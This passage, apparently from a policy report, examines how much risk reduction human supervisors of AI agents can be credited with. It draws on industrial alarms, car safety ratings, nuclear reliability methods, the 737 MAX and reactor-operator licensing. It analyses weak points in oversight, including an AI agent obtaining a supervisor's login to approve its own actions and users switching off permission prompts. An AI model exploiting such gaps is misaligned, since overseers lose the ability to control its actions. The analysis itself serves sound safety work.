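Claiming a risk reduction factor above ten brings stricter requirements. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm with a credit of up to ten as "low integrity". Above ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, which has its own engineering standard. The definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, an association of equipment users, likewise applies the limit to the whole chain. If the operator fails 10% of the time and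 the equipment 2%, the chain fails 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12% of the time, for a factor of 8.5. A typical operator therefore can't support a claim above ten, even with perfect equipment.

Practice varies more widely than these figures. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give alarms no credit, while others give them a risk reduction factor of more than ten. The automation engineers' society, ISA (2016), describes a team that credited one control system with a factor of ten for its automatic control and another ten for its alarms. ISA suggests a combined factor of 100 might be the most anyone should claim for such a system, because a person is involved.

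Suppose an AI agent attempts 10 hazardous actions a year and the deployer can tolerate 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The safeguards together must reduce the rate by a factor of 100. If the supervisor is credited with a factor of ten, one hazardous action a year remains. Other safeguards must provide at least another factor of ten, such as a programmed limit that blocks nine of every ten hazardous actions.

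Multiplying the factors assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the limit blocks the nine actions that are easiest to recognise, the supervisor might miss 40% of the rest, leaving 0.4 hazardous actions a year, four times the target.

### Cars: the share of drivers who can cope

ISO's *Road vehicles*, better known as ISO 26262, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard on three factors, which Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, list as exposure, severity and controllability. Controllability is the credit for the driver:

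| Class | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm | Safety level if severity and exposure are at their highest |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D, the strictest |

To support a C2 rating, a manufacturer can create the fault in a test with 20 drivers, all of whom must control it. Under the zero-failure bound, a perfect result shows only that at least 86% of drivers can control the fault, so even C2 rests partly on engineering judgement. The test is still strict, because a fault that exactly 90% of drivers can control would pass only 12% of the time. A C1 rating would need 299 drivers without a failure, and engineers commonly rely on expert judgement instead.

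These classes describe a share of drivers, not a share of events. If one driver in ten fails to control a fault, the same drivers may fail every time it occurs. Similarly, a deployer who hires a single supervisor may get one who fails every time a particular fault occurs.

The ratings also assume that somebody is driving. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) notes that current risk classification doesn't account for driving automation. A driver who is steering can feel a fault at once, but one who has watched the car steer itself for an hour may need several seconds to take over.

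### Nuclear power: adjusting a base error rate

Nuclear plants have too few accidents for analysts to measure how often operators err during accidents, so *human reliability analysis* starts with a base error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for time, stress, training, the display and other conditions. SPAR-H, a widely used method, has a base rate of 0.1% for an action and 1% for a diagnosis.

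Suppose a supervisor has to diagnose a fault under high stress, which doubles the rate, using a poor display, which multiplies it by ten. The error rate rises from 1% to 20%, and the credit falls from 100 to 5. If the supervisor also has barely enough time, the rate rises by another factor of ten, to an impossible 200%. When at least three conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

*p* = *bM* / [*b*(*M* − 1) + 1]

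Here *b* is the base rate and *M* is the product of the multipliers. With *b* at 1% and *M* at 200, the error rate is 67%.

This requires the analyst to name the conditions that matter, much as a supervisor specification does. But the base rates describe tasks in control rooms, and there is little reason to expect them to apply to an engineer looking for a mistake in an AI's code. HSE warns that even in industry, such methods require expertise and are subject to user error.

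### Dependence between two checkers

A second checker may miss the same errors as the first. Nuclear analysts allow for this with formulas from a 1983 handbook, the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP). They give the probability that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed, where *p* is the second checker's ordinary miss rate. For two checkers who each miss 10%:

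| Dependence | Formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 44 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where the degree of dependence, *a*, is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. If both checkers have the same miss rate, *a* equals the correlation between their misses, which we used in the earlier formula for two AI supervisors with shared blind spots.

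The handbook documents no technical basis for those percentages and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

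Those estimates are shaky because each pair of steps had only 12 to 16 trials, and both steps failed in only one or two of them. Yang and Park also used the SPAR-H base rate of 0.1% because they couldn't measure one for the students. If the students' real base rate was 10% in the pair with the lowest estimate, the dependence would be about 11% instead of 20%. In their preliminary analysis, dependence was lower when the two steps used different parts of the interface, which suggests giving a second checker a different display. With a newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts assess how failure of the first action changes the context of later ones.

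With an AI system, a certifier can measure dependence instead of choosing a level. In the earlier example, two supervisors each missed 20 of 100 seeded errors, including 15 that both missed. The second supervisor missed 75% of what the first missed, so *a* is 69%, above THERP's "high" level. The pair's credit is 6.7, but it would have been 25 if their misses were independent. Requiring two people to confirm a result, as EU law does for some biometric identifications, therefore doesn't justify multiplying their credits.

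### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, if either of two sensors showed that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS acted again after five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high.

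Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation as "major". The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) limits major failures to about one in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones to about one in 10 million and catastrophic ones to about one in a billion. A major failure may therefore occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. When a lower rating depends on the pilots' response, the assessment can in effect credit them with far more risk reduction than the factor of ten usual in a chemical plant. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one failure, such as a faulty sensor, could cause the accident.

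The rating did depend on the pilots. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognise an unintended input and can counter it with ordinary control movements, without a special procedure.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the controls.
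- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. It also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots got none of the other warnings it would cause.

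In service, the left sensor failed on three flights. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Then MCAS began to push the nose down.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several inputs, cut off the electric trim and flew on with manual trim | Landed safely |
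| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 inputs in about six minutes, but the last few only partly | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first input partly and the second fully, then cut off the electric trim, which was apparently on again before the crash | All 157 people died |

The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault, and only one of them landed it. Whether pilots would control the failure therefore depended on which crew was flying. The Ethiopian crew recognised the problem and found the right switches, but this was not enough, because the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column.

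NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It made seven recommendations to FAA:

- Wherever an assessment assumes an immediate and correct response, require Boeing, and makers of other airliners, to consider every alert that could accompany the failure and to change the design, procedures or training if necessary (two recommendations).
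- Notify foreign regulators (one).
- Develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then write them into the certification rules (two).
- Set standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action, then require such systems (two).

The rules have only partly changed since then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a 2020 US law required the FAA to update its requirements and guidance on flight-deck human factors, and required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. The FAA issued a rule on safety management systems in April 2024 (FAA, 2024).

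The FAA's August 2024 rule on safety assessments requires aircraft systems to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition, in time to act on it. It also requires designs to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The FAA names four older NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but none of the seven from 2019. The rule did not change a provision that lets manufacturers of stability systems rely on pilots to counter certain failures with normal control movements.

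Other work was slower. An expert committee advised manufacturers to share the assumptions in their safety assessments with airlines and check them against airlines' experience, and the FAA published this advice with its response (FAA, 2022). The FAA planned to issue new guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, finds that industry guidance still lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative test pilots.

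### Whether the numbers transfer to AI

The experiments described in earlier sections allow a rough check. Converting their detection rates into credits gives:

| Supervisor | Errors or harmful actions stopped | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans with an AI | 67% | 3.0 |
| Programmers looking for silent defects in an agent's code | 39% | 1.6 |
| People questioning an AI about law, medicine and Lojban | 38% | 1.6 |
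| Testers approving Claude Code's commands | 14% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer, on the same commands | 89% | 9.1 |

No group of people came close to a risk reduction factor of ten, the process industry's usual credit. Some of them were laypeople, and the researchers planted difficult errors in the programmers' tasks, so better-qualified supervisors with easier work might do much better. Still, a certifier who gave each group the usual credit would have overstated its risk reduction by a factor of between three and nine.

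The operator's task also differs from the AI supervisor's. An operator responding to an alarm already has a warning that something is wrong and written instructions for what to do, while someone supervising an AI usually has to find the error first. If the AI itself decides when to ask for help, its request serves as the alarm, so the alarm isn't independent of the system it is supposed to guard against.

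A fixed credit is accurate only if errors stay about equally hard to spot, but developers probably eliminate the obvious ones first. Suppose an agent makes 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and its supervisor catches 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones. The supervisor misses 8 of the 50, so it gets credit for reducing errors about sixfold. A new version makes 4 obvious errors and the same 10 subtle ones. The supervisor now misses about 6 of 14, which is only a 2.3-fold reduction. The new version is safer overall, but a safety case that kept the old credit would predict about 2 missed errors instead of 6.

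Operator credits in process plants also suit rare events. HSE uses a probability of failure on demand for safety systems that act at most once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that act more often. The billing agent from the earlier example proposes 15 harmful changes a month, so a supervisor credited with a tenfold risk reduction would still let 18 a year through.

### No credit without measurement?

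A strict certifier could start every supervisor at a credit of 1, meaning no risk reduction, and raise it only on direct evidence. The history of the other methods supports this. Boeing's assumptions were plausible and consistent with official guidance, and THERP's percentages have lacked a documented basis since 1983. A default credit above 1 also gives providers less reason to test.

Under this rule, the certifier would use the lower confidence bound from a test. The bounds from the invented test of the billing agent give credits of about 5.5 for destroyed records, 2.8 for wrong access and 1.6 for wrong charges. The combined credit for the agent's mix of harmful changes is 2.7. A credit of ten would require 29 supervisors to all catch an error, and a credit of 100 would require 299.

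One objection to giving untested supervisors a credit of 1, meaning no risk reduction, is that most supervisors stop something. A provider that gets no credit for them may also decide to save their wages. For an agent that can do only minor damage, a proper test might cost more than the harm it prevents. Even a tested supervisor can be credited wrongly if the test leaves out conditions present in a real failure. Boeing tested its pilots' response, but without the alerts that accompanied the real fault.

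These points justify an exception more than a general default. A certifier could reasonably allow an untested supervisor a credit of up to ten if the job closely resembles answering an alarm, where an independent system detects the problem, the response is always the same, there is plenty of time, and a missed error does limited damage. Most supervision of AI agents doesn't meet those conditions, so the credit should be based on seeded tests in realistic working conditions, measured separately for each kind of error. The supervisor should get no credit for kinds of error that nobody has tested. If the supervisor of the agent with 10 hazardous actions a year had a measured credit of 2.7, the other safeguards would have to reduce risk by a factor of 37 instead of 10.

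## Licensing and staffing the supervisors

A supervisor specification describes the people a safety claim depends on, but the deployer chooses who works each shift, and a deployer under pressure to cut costs may assign someone cheaper instead. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't set an exam for them. Under a licensing scheme, an authority sets or approves the tests that supervisors must pass, states what they may supervise, and can revoke their licenses.

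### Reactor operators

In the United States, nobody may work the controls of a nuclear reactor without a licence from the NRC, except trainees with a licensed operator beside them. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the government's online text of the rules known as Part 55, sets these conditions for power reactors:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | A written examination that samples 14 topics, from reactor theory to emergency procedures |
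| Skill | An operating test, with a walk through the plant and usually a simulator that models that plant's control room |
| Practice before applying | At least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or reactivity |
| Health | A medical examination every two years |
| Scope | Only the facility and controls that the licence names |
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
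| Return after a gap | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant |
| Requalification | A continuous programme with cycles of at most 24 months, a written examination and a yearly operating test |
| Expiry | After six years, or when the operator leaves the employer or no longer needs the licence |

During requalification, operators rehearse events that most of them will never face. Every year they practise a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, among other failures, and every two years they practise rarer tasks such as responding to control rods that won't move. If trainees use the simulator for the five control actions, it must model the plant's most recent load of fuel, and plant staff must correct any discrepancies they find. The NRC (2026) explains in its response to comments on newer rules that an operator trained on a faulty simulator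 may respond wrongly in a real event.

Nuclear plants may write their own licensing examinations and grade the written part, but they must get the NRC's approval for the examinations before using them. This saves the NRC work, though it lets an employer that needs licensed staff help set the test.

Evidence that licensing prevents accidents is mostly indirect. Every US power reactor has licensed operators, so nobody can compare accident rates with and without them. The operators on duty during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were licensed but still cut back the emergency cooling water, because an instrument led them to think the system was too full. The present version of Part 55, which dates from 1987, addresses this kind of mistake through its emphasis on plant-specific simulators.

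Licensing also doesn't help if too few licensed people are at work. 10 CFR 50.54(m) requires at least two operators and two senior operators, who may direct others, on each shift at a single operating reactor. Filling these four posts around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or 17 people working 40 hours each, not counting leave or training. Under the working-hour limits in the eCFR, staff normally get a 10-hour break between work periods and a 34-hour break in any nine days.

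Some of this may soon change. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive fitness-for-duty rules with performance-based ones. Another planned rule would amend Part 55. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to publish that proposal the same month and the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

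### Part 53: licensing by how much the operator matters

In March 2026, the NRC published a second set of rules, Part 53, which applicants for new plants can choose instead of the older ones. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under Part 53, the kind of licence operators need depends on whether the plant relies on them to keep an accident within safety limits.

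A plant that does need them is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility. Its operators need individual licences much like those under Part 55. A plant that doesn't is a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) lists five criteria, which together mean that:

- the plant meets its safety limits in every analysed event without human action;
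- no credible human error, whether a wrong action or a failure to act, can disable the safety features;
- no equipment failure credibly calls for manual operation;
- the plant doesn't need important human actions even as a backup layer of defence.

Operators at a self-reliant plant get a general licence with the job, under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026). The licence covers only the facilities where they work, and the NRC can suspend an individual operator's licence. The employer trains and examines them under a programme that the NRC has approved. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), the employer must also send the NRC a list of their names every year and keep the design within the five criteria. These operators still have to be able to evaluate an emergency and start a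 shutdown.

Part 53 also replaces the fixed minimum crew with a staffing plan. The applicant proposes the number of operators, their positions and their qualifications, and the NRC approves the plan. The plant must then keep the approved number of people. NRC staff argue that this fits the crew to the plant's design and the operators' workload. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that under the older rules, a small reactor or a plant with several modules would need an exemption to use a different crew.

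The NRC refused to relax some other conditions. One commenter called the six-year expiry too burdensome for very small reactors, which may run longer than that on one load of fuel. The NRC replied that renewal checks the operator, who can change regardless of the fuel cycle. An industry group wanted licences to cover a reactor design as well as a location, so that an operator could run identical reactors elsewhere. The NRC answered that one person can already hold a licence for several comparable units belonging to the same company.

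The five criteria closely resemble the earlier test for a supervisor-relative claim, which was whether the claim still holds when the supervisor approves everything and when the supervisor intervenes wrongly. If an AI agent passes both parts, training run by the employer could be enough for its supervisors. The billing agent doesn't pass, so its supervisors would need to be tested individually. Its provider could remove that need by limiting each change to 100 records and backing them all up, if this kept the harm low enough whatever the supervisor did.

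### Pilots, radiologists and driverless fleets

US pilots need a *type rating* to command a jet or any aeroplane over 12,500 pounds. The rating qualifies a person for a particular kind of machine, in addition to a general pilot's licence. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. As with reactor licensing, there is no unlicensed control group against which to measure the system's effect.

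When a regulator counts a new version as the same type, an operator's rating can stay valid even if their training omits what changed. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which shared a type rating with earlier 737s. Pilots who flew the previous generation could switch after a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS, the software involved in both MAX crashes. The FAA required simulator training that covered MCAS before the MAX returned to service in 2020. An AI provider that describes a new model as a minor update would create the same problem if its supervisors' training left out the errors that the update introduced.

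US clinics need a federal certificate to perform mammograms, and the certificate comes with conditions on the people who work there. Radiologists must have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months, and they need eight hours of training in any new kind of mammography before they start using it.

Researchers can study this rule because some radiologists read more mammograms than others. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, compared 120 radiologists. Those who read more mammograms had fewer false alarms but didn't find a significantly larger share of cancers. The study was observational, so it can't show whether practice improved the radiologists or clinics gave more work to the better ones.

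The minimum volume also gives radiologists little practice at finding cancer. With about five cancers per 1,000 screening examinations, a radiologist who reads the minimum of 960 in two years sees about five cancers, far too few to estimate a personal detection rate. A minimum number of approvals for an AI supervisor would have the same weakness, since nearly all the approved actions would be correct.

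Britain plans to license the organisation that runs a driverless service. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government license operators of journeys with no "user in charge", meaning that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. Rules made under section 13 of the Act can cover the renewal, suspension and withdrawal of licences. Operators will face financial and operational requirements, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*. The vehicle needs a separate authorisation.

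The scheme has no track record yet. In December 2025, the Department for Transport began collecting evidence for the detailed rules. It planned to consult again on a draft in the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*. An organisational licence suits a service in which remote staff share the work, because the authority can judge the rosters, equipment and procedures together. But unless the rules also require results for each supervisor, an operator could meet every requirement and still have one remote supervisor who misses most hazards.

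### A licence for the billing agent's supervisors

A licence for supervising an AI agent could borrow from all of these. For the billing agent, it might contain the following (the figures are invented):

| Part of the licence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3 of the agent, on this company's billing system, for approving database changes |
| Examination | Common errors of this version, the company's data and the procedure for pausing the agent |
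| Simulator test | 40 seeded errors among several hundred changes, on the real approval screen |
| False overrides | At most 5% of correct changes in the same test |
| Workload | At most 25 changes a day, with at least five minutes for each |
| Recent practice | At least 300 reviewed changes a quarter; after a gap, two days alongside a licensed supervisor |
| Authority | Can reject a change or pause the agent without permission |
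| Renewal | A yearly simulator test, together with results from seeded errors in ordinary work |

The number of seeded errors determines how well the test separates good supervisors from weak ones. Consider one candidate who catches 90% of errors and another who catches 70%:

| Errors in the test | Pass mark | The 90% candidate passes | The 70% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% of the time | 38% |
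| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 40 | 33 | 96% | 6% |

If the applicants are split evenly between the two kinds, their average detection rate is 80%. Among those who pass the 40-error test, it is about 89%, so the number of harmful actions that get through falls by almost half. The 10-error test raises the average to only 84%.

Retakes make the test less selective. With three independent attempts at the 20-error test, the weaker candidate has a 56% chance of passing at least once. To limit this, Part 55 requires candidates to wait two months after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after each later one, and to report what further training they have had. An AI supervision licence could set the same conditions and use new errors in each test.

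A supervisor's attention is hard to test in a simulator. At the billing agent's real error rate of 1.5%, a candidate would have to review about 2,700 changes to see 40 errors, which would take more than 100 working days at 25 changes a day. The examination therefore has to pack the errors closer together. Candidates will then expect them, so the licence also needs results from errors seeded in daily work.

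The company also needs spare licence holders. Its workload requires two supervisors a day. If each is absent one day in ten, two licence holders will both be present only 81% of the time, leaving the company short on about four days a month. With a third, at least two will be present 97% of the time. On the remaining days the agent has to make fewer changes, because the company will be tempted to let the one supervisor present review all 50.

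Reactor rules offer two models for a supervisor's authority. When a plant moves fuel under Part 53, a qualified supervisor generally has to watch the work directly, and the employer may not give that person other duties during it, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026). In an emergency, a licensed operator of suitable rank can approve an action that departs from the plant's licence if it is needed immediately to protect public safety. A company could free its supervisor from other work during large data migrations and name the person who can pause the agent when the usual procedure doesn't fit.

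Part 55 is a weaker model in one respect, because the licence ends when the operator leaves the job. A supervisor who pauses a profitable agent more often than the employer likes could then lose both their job and their licence. Splitting the licence would reduce the pressure to let the agent run. The supervisor would keep a general qualification for life or until renewal, and only the permission for a particular agent and company would end with the job.

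### Supervisors as targets

An attacker who wants a harmful change approved may find it easier to deceive or bribe the supervisor than to break into the database. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses this risk by treating oversight as a computer system with people in it. It maps who sends information or instructions to whom, then uses a standard security checklist to look for ways to impersonate, tamper with or disable each part. It finds threats to all four things an overseer needs: understanding of the system, power to intervene, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions.

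| Threat | Effect | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing or intercepted messages | An attacker logs in as the supervisor and approves changes | Phishing drills, encryption and a physical security key |
| The AI agent obtains the supervisor's login | The agent approves its own actions | Credentials that the agent's tools can't reach |
| Bribery | The supervisor approves harmful changes for money | Anti-bribery training and disclosure of conflicts of interest |
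| Threats against the supervisor | The supervisor acts under someone else's control | A rehearsed way to report threats, and a secure channel for whistleblowers |
| A flood of network traffic | The supervisor can't see the agent's actions or stop them | Changes that wait until someone can review them |

Ditz and colleagues propose the encryption, training and reporting measures, along with intrusion detection and regular simulated attacks. The other safeguards follow from the threats they describe. Their model is generic, so it doesn't estimate how likely any attack is or how well the measures work. They advise anyone running a real oversight system to repeat the analysis with its actual software.

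Several of these threats bypass the licence. An examination can't detect a stolen login, and a bribed supervisor could catch every seeded error but still approve the change they were paid to approve. The company can make bribery harder by assigning changes to supervisors at random. If one of three supervisors has been bribed, a given change has a one-in-three chance of going to that person. Over five attempts, the chance of reaching them at least once rises to 87%, but the honest supervisors would probably reject some of those attempts. The logged rejections would be useful evidence only if neither the agent nor the supervisors can alter the logs.

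The test also needs protection, because a supervisor who learns which changes are seeded can get a perfect score without checking anything else. Under Part 55, an examination is compromised if anything affected its fairness, whatever the intent, or would have if undetected. The NRC also requires plants to keep operators' examination answers for later audits. A certifier could require the same for seeded tests and withhold the list of seeded errors from supervisors and their managers.

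Personal fitness rules should depend on what is at stake. Reactor operators undergo drug and alcohol testing and must report a felony conviction within 30 days. Such checks would be intrusive for someone who approves billing changes from home, and would probably prevent little harm. It seems better to limit that person's working hours and let them stop work when unwell without losing pay. A supervisor whose agent controls a power grid may need rules closer to those for reactor operators.

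### Is licensing worth it?

Experience was an unreliable guide to detection in the programming and mammography experiments, so a licence that only counted years or courses could admit weak supervisors. That is a good reason to test candidates on seeded errors, and to keep the licence's scope narrow, since people who do well on one task may do badly on another.

Narrow licences cost more because supervisors need one for each system. If examinations and practice take 60 hours per person in the first year, the billing agent's three supervisors need 180 hours. Together they spend about 1,000 hours a year reviewing, so licensing adds 18%. At a small firm with five changes a day and two supervisors, licensing would take 120 hours, more than the roughly 100 hours spent reviewing. Large companies could absorb these costs but small competitors might not be able to, so established providers would have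 a reason to lobby for stricter licences than safety requires.

Small firms could share supervisors. A company that employed licensed supervisors and reviewed changes for 20 customers would spread the cost and keep its staff in practice, but they would know each customer's billing system less well. The authority could license that company, as Britain intends to do with driverless services, and check samples of its supervisors' results.

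The speed of AI development is harder to deal with, because a provider may replace a model several times a year, whereas a reactor changes slowly enough for a six-year licence. Part 55 lets the NRC waive examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable facility who has also learned the new plant's procedures. Supervisors of a new model version could similarly take a short test on the errors that are new or more common, and the authority could extend their licences if they do as well as before. But providers would have to find those errors before release. Where they can't, the authority would be guessing that the versions are comparable, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

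Nobody could license everyone who uses a general-purpose assistant. A one-hour test for a million users would take more than 500 person-years, and most users do nothing with the assistant that could seriously hurt anyone. The provider can restrict the dangerous functions instead. Anyone might use the assistant to draft an email or compare prices, but only people who have passed a test could let it delete shared files or make payments above a set amount. For everyone else, the assistant could prepare those actions but not carry them out.

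Such limits work only if the assistant enforces them. The Claude Code sessions that skipped permission prompts show that many users will switch off a check when they can. If a qualified user can hand their login to a colleague, or an unqualified user can split a large payment into ten small ones, the provider has to treat the function as open to everybody. When making a safety claim for that function, the provider should then assume that the user approves whatever the assistant proposes.

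## Deciding when a certificate lapses

A certified claim can become false after the test, even if nobody made a mistake during it. The provider of the billing agent claimed that version 3, with supervisors who meet the specification, makes on average at most 3 harmful changes per 10,000 actions. Any of these changes could make that false:

| Change | Example | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|---|
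| New model version | Version 4 destroys fewer records but sets more wrong charges | Supervisors catch a smaller share of wrong charges |
| New interface | A redesign puts the agent's own summary back at the top | Engineers may read it and skip the preview |
| New supervisors | Engineers from another team approve changes at night | They don't know the billing system |
| Higher workload | Two supervisors share 80 changes a day | Each reviews 40 instead of 25 |
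| New site or task | A foreign subsidiary adopts the agent | Its tax rules make wrong charges harder to recognise |
| A more reliable AI | Supervisors go months without seeing an error | They stop checking |

Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to retest human oversight, and whether an AI update or a change of staff should prompt a new test. A certifier can settle this in advance for a particular system by writing conditions into the certificate, such as the version number or the daily limit. If the deployer departs from one of them, the certificate lapses at once. Nobody has to prove that detection has fallen, because no test covers the new conditions. Hiring a new supervisor who meets the specification does not cause a lapse.

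The last change in the table is harder to catch, because the rosters and the settings can stay the same. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people need practice to keep their judgement, and the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Weaker oversight doesn't always mean more harm. If a better version of the billing agent attempted only 6 harmful changes instead of 15, the claim would hold as long as supervisors stopped half of them. But if a faulty update later brought back the 15 harmful changes while supervisors were stopping only 45%, about 8 would get through.

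### Loss of skill: the colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and from then on switched it on or off depending on the date.

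The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Procedures | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
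|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in procedures without AI (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

These percentages are not detection rates in the sense used for supervisors, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. Suppose 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods. The doctors would have found adenomas in 71% of those patients before AI and 56% afterwards. But if only 32% of the later patients had an adenoma, the second figure would be 70%, and the doctors would have lost almost no skill.

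The patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI and no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two centres started with unusually high rates, which might have fallen anyway.

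van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when AI reliably does one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

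Two other studies found no loss. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high rates. The team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

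| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. But the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill might drop while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, as they did in Poland, and recover once the AI is removed.

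Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair. The evidence justifies measuring whether supervisors lose skill, but not assuming that they all do. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separate audits of performance with and without AI, and regular practice with the AI switched off. The billing company could have its engineers check some changes each quarter without the agent's summary. If they did worse each time, the company would know they were losing skill before an emergency forced them to work alone.

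### A monitoring rule

Between formal tests, the certifier can track the detection rate on a *control chart*, which compares each month's result with a limit set in advance. A common limit is three standard errors below the expected rate. With a certified rate *p* of 90% and *n* = 200 independent seeded errors a month, it is

*p* − 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.90 − 3 × 0.0212 = 0.836

Supervisors should catch about 180 of the 200. The limit of 83.6% corresponds to 167.3 catches, so 167 or fewer trigger a review.

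Chance alone sets off this alarm in about 0.3% of months, or about once every 29 years. That is rare for one deployer, but a certifier who monitors 100 of them should expect three or four false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than automatically cancel the certificate.

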